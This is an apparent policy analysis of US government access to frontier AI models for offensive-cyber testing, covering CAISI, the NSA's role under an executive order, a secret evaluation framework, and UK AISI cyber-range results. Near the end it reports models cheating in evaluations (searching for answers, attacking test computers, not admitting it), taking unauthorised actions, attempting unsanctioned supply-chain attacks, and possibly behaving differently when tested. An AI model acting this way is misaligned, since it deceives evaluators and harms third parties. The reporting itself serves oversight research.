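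These terms give CAISI much of what it needs to measure a model's offensive cyber capability. The notice does not mention a right to fine-tune the model or see developers' logs, and it sets no minimum time between CAISI's access and the model's release. The word "frequently" also allows a developer to supply only the safeguarded version.

Evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies that CAISI convenes. CISA staff could in principle learn about a model this way without having it on their own systems. In April, however, CAISI had Mythos Preview while CISA was still waiting for it, so testing elsewhere in the government was no substitute for using the model.

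Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the May agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The agreements still did not cover every large American developer. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reported that the White House was pressing Meta in late June to submit its models.

### The nuclear precedent

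Anthropic had already begun a partnership in 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. Anthropic put a version of Claude in a top-secret computing environment, where the agency's specialists could test whether it would help someone build a nuclear weapon. They could ask questions there that would have revealed secrets if typed into Anthropic's ordinary service.

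The specialists then drew up a list of warning signs that Anthropic's engineers were allowed to read. The company used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught about 95% of the weapons questions in a set of artificial test prompts, with no false alarms. The agency learned how the model behaved, and Anthropic learned what to block without learning how to build a bomb, so neither had to give up its main secrets.

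This arrangement is a good example of how to test in secret, but cyber work is harder to divide this way. The government already knew most of the dangerous facts about nuclear weapons and could recognise them in an answer. A model that finds zero-days produces new dangerous facts, so the NSA can't give a developer a complete list of what to look for. The flaws also change as software changes. An agency would have to repeat the exercise with each new model, and would probably have to search for flaws itself as well as check the model's answers.

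### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

The companies also run their own access programmes. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview for defence. By June it had shared the model with 150 of them, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). OpenAI has a similar programme for its cyber model, called Daybreak. ABC 17 News reported that OpenAI also offered its most advanced models to vetted bodies at every level of government.

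An agency in one of these programmes has much the same access as a bank or a software company. It can try the model on its own systems, and in Glasswing Anthropic monitored requests without blocking them, so refusals were less of a problem than in the public service. The monitoring also let Anthropic see what its partners asked. A civilian agency looking for flaws in its own websites might accept that, but an intelligence service would not want a company to have a record of its questions about a foreign router. The NSA has reached separate terms with Anthropic. DiMolfetta relays a New York Times report that the NSA is using Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

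The programmes also let the company decide who got access first. Anthropic had no obligation to put government defenders ahead of commercial customers, and CISA waited while dozens of private organisations used the model. The executive order gave the government a formal role in that decision.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3, on frontier models, gave officials 60 days to set up a way to measure models and a way for developers to share them.

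The first task is a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models' advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead this work and consult the White House and NIST. They share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the NSA may know how a model scored when its developer does not.

The NSA's director then makes the determination, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Defense Department. NIST and its testing unit, CAISI, advise on the design of the benchmark, but the order does not require the director to consult them on the determination. So CAISI, the unit with the most experience of testing unreleased models, could be absent when the government decides what the results mean.

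Christopher Koopman, head of the technology policy group Abundance Institute, observed that only part of this is voluntary. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post that Breaking Defense quotes. The order doesn't prevent the NSA from running its benchmark on a model that it has bought or that anyone can use. But the NSA needs the developer's help to test an unreleased model, so the order lets developers ask for a ruling on models "under development". The order doesn't specify what access the NSA gets for that ruling, or how long the ruling may take.

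Once a model counts as covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, so offering only a week would still meet the terms. An earlier draft had 90 days, but Trump called off the signing a few hours beforehand because he feared that parts of the draft would make America lose its lead over China. David Sacks, the White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, said that with 30 days companies could take part "without delaying new model releases". If he is right, the government gave up two months of possible testing in return for wider participation. That could be worthwhile, since the government gets no early access from developers that don't take part.

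The order requires suitable protection for the company's secrets during this period, including rules on cybersecurity, insider threats and how officials may use the model. It doesn't specify what kind of access officials get, so either a version with safeguards on, used through the company's website, or a copy on a classified network would satisfy the wording. If the rules on use allow only testing, the NSA can't yet use the model for its own work during the 30 days.

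Next, the developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that will get the model early. The stated purposes are secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure. Under a separate section, CISA must help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". In principle, this addresses the problem CISA had in April because it makes someone responsible for getting models to civilian defenders, but it sets no deadline for doing so.

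Finally, the order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have used the order to create such a requirement, because the order invokes no law that would permit one and courts would quickly block the attempt. The provision limits only what officials can do under section 3, and they keep their other powers. Ten days later, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thinks officials have broken this provision can't sue under the order.

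The 30-day period applies only to models that a developer plans to release. A developer that plans to keep a model for its own use may still ask whether the model would be covered. If VandeHei is right that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, its reviews may go well beyond what the text describes.

### The framework of August 2026

A White House official announced on August 3 that the voluntary framework had been ready by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those present. Forlini's sources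 described the document as a draft, so either the White House had declared it finished too soon or the companies expected further changes.

The public has never seen the framework. Three anonymous sources told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Under the order, the framework should set rules for confidentiality, security and use during the 30 days, and a method for choosing trusted partners. Nobody outside the process can tell whether it also gives the government models without safeguards, a right to fine-tune them or a copy for classified networks. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and whether they could be shared with foreign governments.

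Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the White House left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. For most purposes this matters little to the government, because an agency can examine such a model in detail as soon as it is released. But the government gets no warning before release, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous. If the next model as capable as Mythos Preview were open-weight, defenders and attackers would get it on the same day.

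Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four government offices on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the group wants to know what the document contains, which companies take part, and what legal authority the scheme has. The White House science office soon handed over 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out, and *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows pictures of the first twenty.

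On October 30 the national cyber director's office refused to release any of the 30 records it had found for itself and three other offices. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that accompanied the refusal. The index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a draft of the executive order from May, and 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners. The framework document is dated July 31, which supports the White House's statement that it met the deadline.

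In August a government official implied to Axios that the framework was unclassified, saying that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In October the government withheld it partly under the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information. The two positions are hard to reconcile, though parts of the document may be classified, or officials may have classified it after the interview. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) had said that the group was asking only for the procedure, the participants and the terms, not for the benchmark or the threshold.

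There is a good case for keeping the benchmark itself secret. A developer that knew the threshold could train or test its model to stay just below it, and a foreign government could learn what the NSA can measure. Thieves could use a list of trusted partners to choose targets. These arguments are much weaker for keeping secret the confidentiality rules or the number of days officials may keep a model. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected that a country can't regulate such important technology through "secret, voluntary rules".

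Keeping the framework secret also gives some companies an advantage over others. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that the preview mostly left out open-source developers. A company that has read the framework can plan a model's release around it, while a newcomer has to guess. Protect Democracy calls this a severe information asymmetry between industry insiders and everyone else. The framework could be widening this gap while narrowing the one between developers and agencies.

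Kosiba's remarks in late August are the best public evidence of how the NSA sees its role. He said that the agency would "take advantage" of access to all the models, and that many conversations were under way in the industry, especially among frontier companies. He did not say whether any company had handed over an unreleased model. The NSA also has reasons other than testing to want access to every model. A national security directive from June required intelligence and defence agencies to form close partnerships with AI companies, give their staff the most advanced models without delay, and avoid relying on a single supplier.

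### The NSA as author and judge of the standard

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order's wording is slightly ambiguous because it makes three departments jointly responsible for the benchmark and the threshold, then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult the others but doesn't need their agreement. On either reading, the director makes an important final decision.

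The NSA also has a reason to set the threshold low. It wants advanced models for its own work, and when the director labels a model as covered, the government can ask for it a month early. A developer that disagreed with the label would have to dispute a test it had not seen.

The federation proposes that federally funded research and development centres check the evaluations. These are non-profit organisations that do research for a government sponsor under long-term contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do under FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and expense,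 but says these centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and Defense Department contracts.

That reply deals with money better than with time. If developers offer at most 30 days of access, a second assessment has to fit into those 30 days or happen before they begin. The centres would also be more independent of the developers than of the NSA. The federation's list includes the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, which the NSA sponsors. Its staff could catch a faulty test, but they might hesitate to tell the NSA that it had set the threshold to suit itself.

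Defenders of the order can point out that few people in government have the skill to judge a hacking tool and that, by VandeHei's account, they are concentrated at the NSA. A decision made outside the agency might be more independent but also more likely to be wrong.

CAISI could provide a check without a new contractor. In June, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House after press reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings. His letter (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026) asked that CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and publish research where possible. CAISI has no hacking operations to equip, so it has less reason to want a low threshold. It also tests many of the same models under its own agreements. If CAISI and the NSA reached different conclusions about a model, officials would at least know that one of the tests needed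 rechecking.

The federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. This proposal would be easier to adopt because it wouldn't disclose anything about the threshold. A water company could find out whether it qualified without learning how the NSA scores a model.

### Whether the voluntary scheme became licensing

Critics from different political camps say that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. On June 26 the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had set up an involuntary approval system from the start, and that the actions against Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved it. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that, although no single step amounts to licensing, the government's steps together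 do, because officials decide what standard a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public gets it.

The events around GPT-5.6 support this. When OpenAI began the limited release, Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch and was working with the government to reach one as fast as it could. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light", and the model came out the next day. OpenAI had agreed to the limits two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Protect Democracy's complaint states that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

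In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two anonymous sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need the government's approval for their lists of early users, including those in Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports both accounts but sides with the sources.

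The index of withheld records suggests that they were at least partly right. According to Bot Mutiny, the index describes the 28 messages, sent between June 25 and September 17, as identifying trusted partners "cleared" for access to a covered model before its release. The names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the national cyber director's office. So officials were clearing early users, and had begun five weeks before the framework was finished. The index does not show whether they ever removed any names. Clearing early users is also not the same as approving a public release, so the official's denial could be accurate about releases but incomplete.

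The Center for American Progress worries that a president could misuse this power, for example by letting one political party's national committee have a model before an election and refusing the other. There is no evidence of such misuse, but outsiders would have no way to find out, because the criteria are unpublished and the list is secret. The Center accepts that a government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and review by the courts.

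The scheme is still legally voluntary and has no published penalty for staying out. Meta had not signed an agreement by late June, and open-weight developers are outside the programme. For Anthropic and OpenAI, though, refusing a request has looked risky since June. If VandeHei's report that the administration rejected or pulled back several models is correct, those models needed approval in practice, despite what the order promised. He thinks the secret cooperation over encryption was "smart, proactive thinking", and officials and companies did deal with a serious problem for months without waiting for a law.

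This pressure probably helps agencies learn about models that companies want to sell, since a developer that expects trouble for skipping the process has a strong reason to hand over its model. But it may reduce what agencies learn about models that companies could keep for themselves. A developer could avoid the process by using its best model only in-house, and section 3 would not require it to show that model to the NSA.

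## What a government test can establish

If a model breaks into an agency's test network, the agency knows that the model can do so under those conditions. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model can't, because it might have succeeded with more computing power, a better prompt or another attempt.

### Kinds of cyber evaluation

The simplest kind of test is a single hacking challenge, usually a capture-the-flag exercise. UK AISI has 96 of these and uses 70 of them to compare models over time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts the 70 by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 need an expert with more than ten. Testers cap the number of tokens a model can use in each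 attempt. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A model uses them for both thinking and acting, so the cap limits how much computing it can do.

Single challenges are easy to score and isolate particular skills, such as cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code, but they don't measure planning. Irregular, a private company that tests models' hacking skills, often sees models do well on separate tasks but fail to put them in order or recover from their own errors (*CyScenarioBench*).

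Testers measure planning with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database, which takes 32 steps. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model works in a standard agent loop with a collection of hacking programs and can use up to 100 million tokens. Software condenses the model's earlier work so that it doesn't run out of memory.

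The Last Ones has no defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off alarms, so a model that a real bank's security team would catch within minutes could still get full marks. The steps also differ in difficulty, as TechInformed points out, so a model that completes 16 of the 32 has not necessarily done half the work.

Testers can also use real software. In the ExploitBench benchmark, the model gets a known vulnerability and has to write a working exploit for it. The top grade is for an exploit that lets the attacker run any code. Searching for unknown flaws is closer to what attackers and defenders do, but it is harder to score because nobody has a list of the right answers and someone has to check every report. If a model finds 12 flaws, the tester can't tell whether it found most of them or hardly any. If it finds none, the tester can't tell whether that is because the model is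 weak or because the software is sound.

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps a person. Testers give the same task to two groups, only one of which has the model. In a hypothetical trial where 4 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 12 of 20 succeed with it, the model raises the success rate by 40 percentage points. Such trials are slow, and their results depend on who takes part, since a model that greatly helps a novice might add nothing for an NSA operator. They also matter less once an agent can carry out an attack by itself. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, compared agents with people in offensive operations and concluded that future tests probably need active defenders, although these make a test much more expensive and its result dependent on the defenders' skill.

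### UK AISI's results

The best models could do apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and began to complete expert-level ones in 2025, according to the first trends report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). By April 2026, AISI had found that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. It was also the first model to finish a multi-step test called The Last Ones. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

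The institute has since tested newer models and built harder ranges. One range, Cooling Tower, imitates a network that controls industrial equipment. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research.

| Range | Model | Results published | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
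| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

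The two versions of Mythos Preview were checkpoints of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that later versions of one model can noticeably change AISI's estimates. But the rise from three successes to six could be partly luck. With ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with about 26% to 88%.

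The institute also estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of the longest tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a human expert. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

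These time horizons are rough estimates. Testers timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

### How scores rise with computing

The same model can look weak or strong depending on its token budget. In March 2026, UK AISI and Irregular reported that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget generally raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which works out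 to about five points per doubling.

By July the institute had stopped treating a model's ability as a single number. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that testers should plot scores against the amount of computing used. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound. For the best current models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the estimated time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. A task that a person finishes in a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A fixed cap therefore cuts models off first on the long tasks, which are the ones most like a real intrusion.

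However, UK AISI still uses the low cap of 2.5 million tokens to track progress. Without a cap, the newest models succeed so often that it can't calculate their horizons. Results under the low cap are comparable from year to year, but they understate what an attacker with a bigger budget could do, so one score can't both track progress and estimate that threat. In a July note, METR (2026) recommends reporting the plain score when extra spending hardly changes it, and otherwise using a measure that takes spending into account.

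Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This would be useful to an agency like CISA, because far more criminals can afford an attack that costs $100 than one that costs $100,000.

### Zero Energy

UK AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder than its earlier ranges. It has stronger security controls and no planted way in, so the models had to find one. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models succeeded in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off and no human help.

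GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median cost per success was about $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier. The testers seem to have been most struck that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its ranges before (Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026)).

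A set-up mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they started as an attacker who already has a foothold, so the test can't show whether they could get in from outside. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. It has automated defences but no security team, so the test can't show whether the models could stay hidden.

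An intelligence agency such as the NSA or GCHQ may already have a foothold, so the mistake may have made the test more relevant to it. The test measured what a model could do after human operators had got it inside. A bank would care more about whether the model could get in at all.

Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised UK AISI. The institute designed the range in consultation with the NCSC, which published its own response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). In Britain, at least, national defenders quickly learned what government testers had found about this model.

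### CAISI's public evaluations

CAISI's most detailed public evaluations in 2025 and 2026 are of Chinese models, so the public has seen little of what it knows about unreleased American ones. The first, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. Late that year, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model scored 40% on the public Cybench exercises, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. It came closer on CVE-Bench, which uses publicly known vulnerabilities, scoring 50.5% to GPT-5's 65.6%.

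The same results show that comparisons between models depend heavily on the choice of test. GPT-5 beat Anthropic's Opus 4 by almost 27 points on Cybench but trailed it by about one point on CVE-Bench. An official who saw the results of only one benchmark could easily have misjudged how the two companies compared.

On May 1, 2026, CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. The cyber part used 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a platform developed at Arizona State University, with a limit of 1 million weighted tokens for each one. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved an estimated 32%, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on only some of the challenges and estimated its results on the rest statistically.

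CAISI combined these results with tests of software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance of success is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

CAISI then converted the abilities into a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. On this combined measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*).

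In July CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out the month after press reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing. The testers could run only some of their evaluations because of how the model was hosted. They switched off safeguards on the American models to measure the models' full ability. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. According to The Decoder, the American models reached the top grade, full code execution, on 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none.

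The range results were less reassuring. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of The Last Ones, against 28.5 for the top American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. An attacker who could run it repeatedly would eventually succeed on a similar network. Moonshot later released the weights, so anyone can now run the model repeatedly.

### When developers and governments test the same model

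DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest case of a developer and a government disagreeing about a model's capabilities. By DeepSeek's figures, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier. CAISI thought it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI's figure was lower mostly because it chose different tests, not because it ran the model badly. It used the developer's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on a science benchmark to check for mistakes. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and some were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained its model on those. DeepSeek chose which results to report and had an obvious commercial reason to choose flattering ones.

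CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, so it had an interest in the result. But UK AISI also found a longer lag than DeepSeek's figures suggest. On UK AISI's 70 short challenges, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best cyber models. CAISI's eight-month lag is compatible with UK AISI's five-month lag because CAISI's figure covers five subjects and UK AISI's covers only short cyber tasks.

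Anthropic's and UK AISI's figures for Mythos Preview do not conflict, because they come from different tests. Anthropic reported that the model had solved every Cybench challenge it was given, while UK AISI reported 73% on expert tasks and three successes in ten on the range. Cybench is public and had become too easy, whereas UK AISI wrote its own tasks and designed some for people with more than ten years' experience. Anthropic's most striking results were exploits for real browsers and operating systems, which UK AISI's published tests did not cover. The two sets of results support the same broad conclusion, but neither confirms the other's figures.

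The government test of GPT-6 Astra came after OpenAI had reached its own conclusion. A model qualifies for "Critical", OpenAI's highest danger rating for cyber skills, if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this rating for the coming Astra model, and it released GPT-6 Astra as its first "Critical" model. UK AISI's December result supports the rating under the second criterion, new attacks on well-defended targets.

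Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had come to a more cautious conclusion: the model could threaten real systems, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The most likely explanation for the difference is that "hardened" covers a wide range of defences, and Zero Energy's models started with a foothold and faced no security team. The budgets may have differed too. Irregular also measured how well models avoid detection, which UK AISI's ranges do not. GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its stealth had barely improved even though it had become much better at breaking in. That score may be the most important figure published about the model for an agency planning covert operations.

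### Why a failed attempt is weak evidence

Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that a model can complete a certain attack, and then the model fails their test. How far they should lower their estimate depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it.

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 500 can complete the attack and 500 cannot. If the test reveals a real ability 60% of the time, it catches 300 of the capable models and misses 200. All 500 incapable models fail as well, so 200 of the 700 that fail are in fact capable, or about 29%. If the test reveals a real ability 95% of the time, it misses only 25 capable models, and the share falls to 25 in 525, or about 5%. In general, if the estimate before the test is *p* and the test reveals a real ability with probability *d*, the estimate after a failure is

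*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*].

A developer and an agency can therefore see the same model fail and have good reason to draw different conclusions. A developer with a version that never refuses, a large computing budget and staff who know the model's habits might run the 95% test. An agency with a few attempts through the ordinary service might run the 60% test. To get its estimate down to 10%, the agency would need a test that revealed a real ability about 89% of the time. It could rely on the developer's result instead, but only if it knew how thorough the developer's test had been.

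The starting estimate matters as well. If officials are 90% sure that a model has the ability, perhaps because its predecessor almost did, a failure on the 60% test lowers their estimate only to 78%. Even a failure on the 95% test leaves it at 31%. As models improve, officials have reason to start from higher estimates, so a failure should reassure them less than before.

A test is more likely to reveal an ability if the model gets more attempts. If a model's true success rate on a range is 30%, as it appeared to be for the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a single attempt would fail 70% of the time. Five attempts would all fail about 17% of the time, and ten about 3%. For a model that succeeds one time in ten, as Kimi K3 did, ten attempts would all fail about 35% of the time.

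Repeating a test does not help if every attempt has the same fault. No model that UK AISI tested has finished The Last Ones, a cyber range, on fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who capped the budget at 10 million could probably run the range a hundred times without seeing a success, even with a model that often succeeds at 100 million.

A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In 2025 UK AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its own tests and found problems such as refusals and faulty tools. In April 2026 Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range the following month. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are also inconclusive because, as AISI notes, more time, more tokens or different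 prompts might have helped.

### When a success misleads

A success is usually much stronger evidence, but a model may reach the answer without using the skill the test is meant to measure. UK AISI counts it as cheating when a model breaks the rules or goes outside the scope of the task, whether or not it intends to deceive. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July, every model examined had tried to cheat in some cyber tests. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the computers running the test.

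Most of these attempts failed, or the testers caught them. UK AISI checks transcripts by hand before publishing and believes that undetected cheating has not inflated its results. But checking takes time, and testers can't just ask the models, because they did not reliably admit what they had done. CAISI has found cheating too. NIST reports that in three cases GPT-5 solved Cybench challenges by finding the answers online.

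Cutting off the internet stops this kind of cheating, but it also removes something that every real attacker has. AISI gave this as its reason for leaving the connection on during the test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. That test compared two ranges across seven models and 122 runs. For Zero Energy, AISI kept the internet off throughout.

### Saturation and short windows

Like Cybench, ExploitBench has become saturated, meaning it is too easy to measure further improvement. The leading American models averaged 76.2% on it in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in September. OpenAI then tested the model on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, and it scored only 39% (noze's *GPT-6 Astra*). The new flaws may have been harder, or the model may have learned about some of the old ones in training. Either way, the perfect score was a poor guide to the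 model's performance on recent flaws.

Irregular's tests are reaching the same limit. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's separate challenges in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 94% and 85%. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* recommends moving to tests of whole operations while also building harder single tasks. But models may soon solve harder tests too. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time UK AISI used it.

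An agency that keeps vulnerabilities secret for its own operations has an advantage in testing models, because those vulnerabilities can't be in any model's training data. The NSA could use them as test questions, though only on computers that the developer can't see. CISA and CAISI would have to write new challenges or wait for new flaws to be discovered.

Five months is also much longer than the 30 days of early access that the American executive order allows. An agency has to have its tests ready before a model arrives, when it can only guess how strong the model will be. Running the tests costs little. At UK AISI's reported average of $10 for a run of up to 50 million tokens, five attempts at each of its 96 short tasks would cost about $4,800. Reading the transcripts takes longer. UK AISI warns that faster releases may leave outside testers too little time to verify their results. Cheating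 by GPT-5.6 Sol also badly affected METR's evaluation of the model.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which can make their abilities and restraint hard to judge.

### What outside testers add

OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical" before UK AISI's Zero Energy result. UK AISI gave the public independent confirmation and a good deal of new detail, but it did not discover a danger that OpenAI had missed. This partly supports the view that outside tests are redundant if developers have better access to their models and more time with them.

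A better example of a discovery came just after the release of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had praised for "respecting task boundaries". On September 28, UK AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In such an attack, the intruder tampers with software the victim gets from someone else. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts OpenAI's description with what independent testers found.

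This finding is about how the model behaves, not how skilled it is. OpenAI may also have seen the behaviour and judged it too rare to mention. Even so, customers who had only the company's announcement would have expected the new model to stay within its instructions, and UK AISI gave them a specific reason to doubt this.

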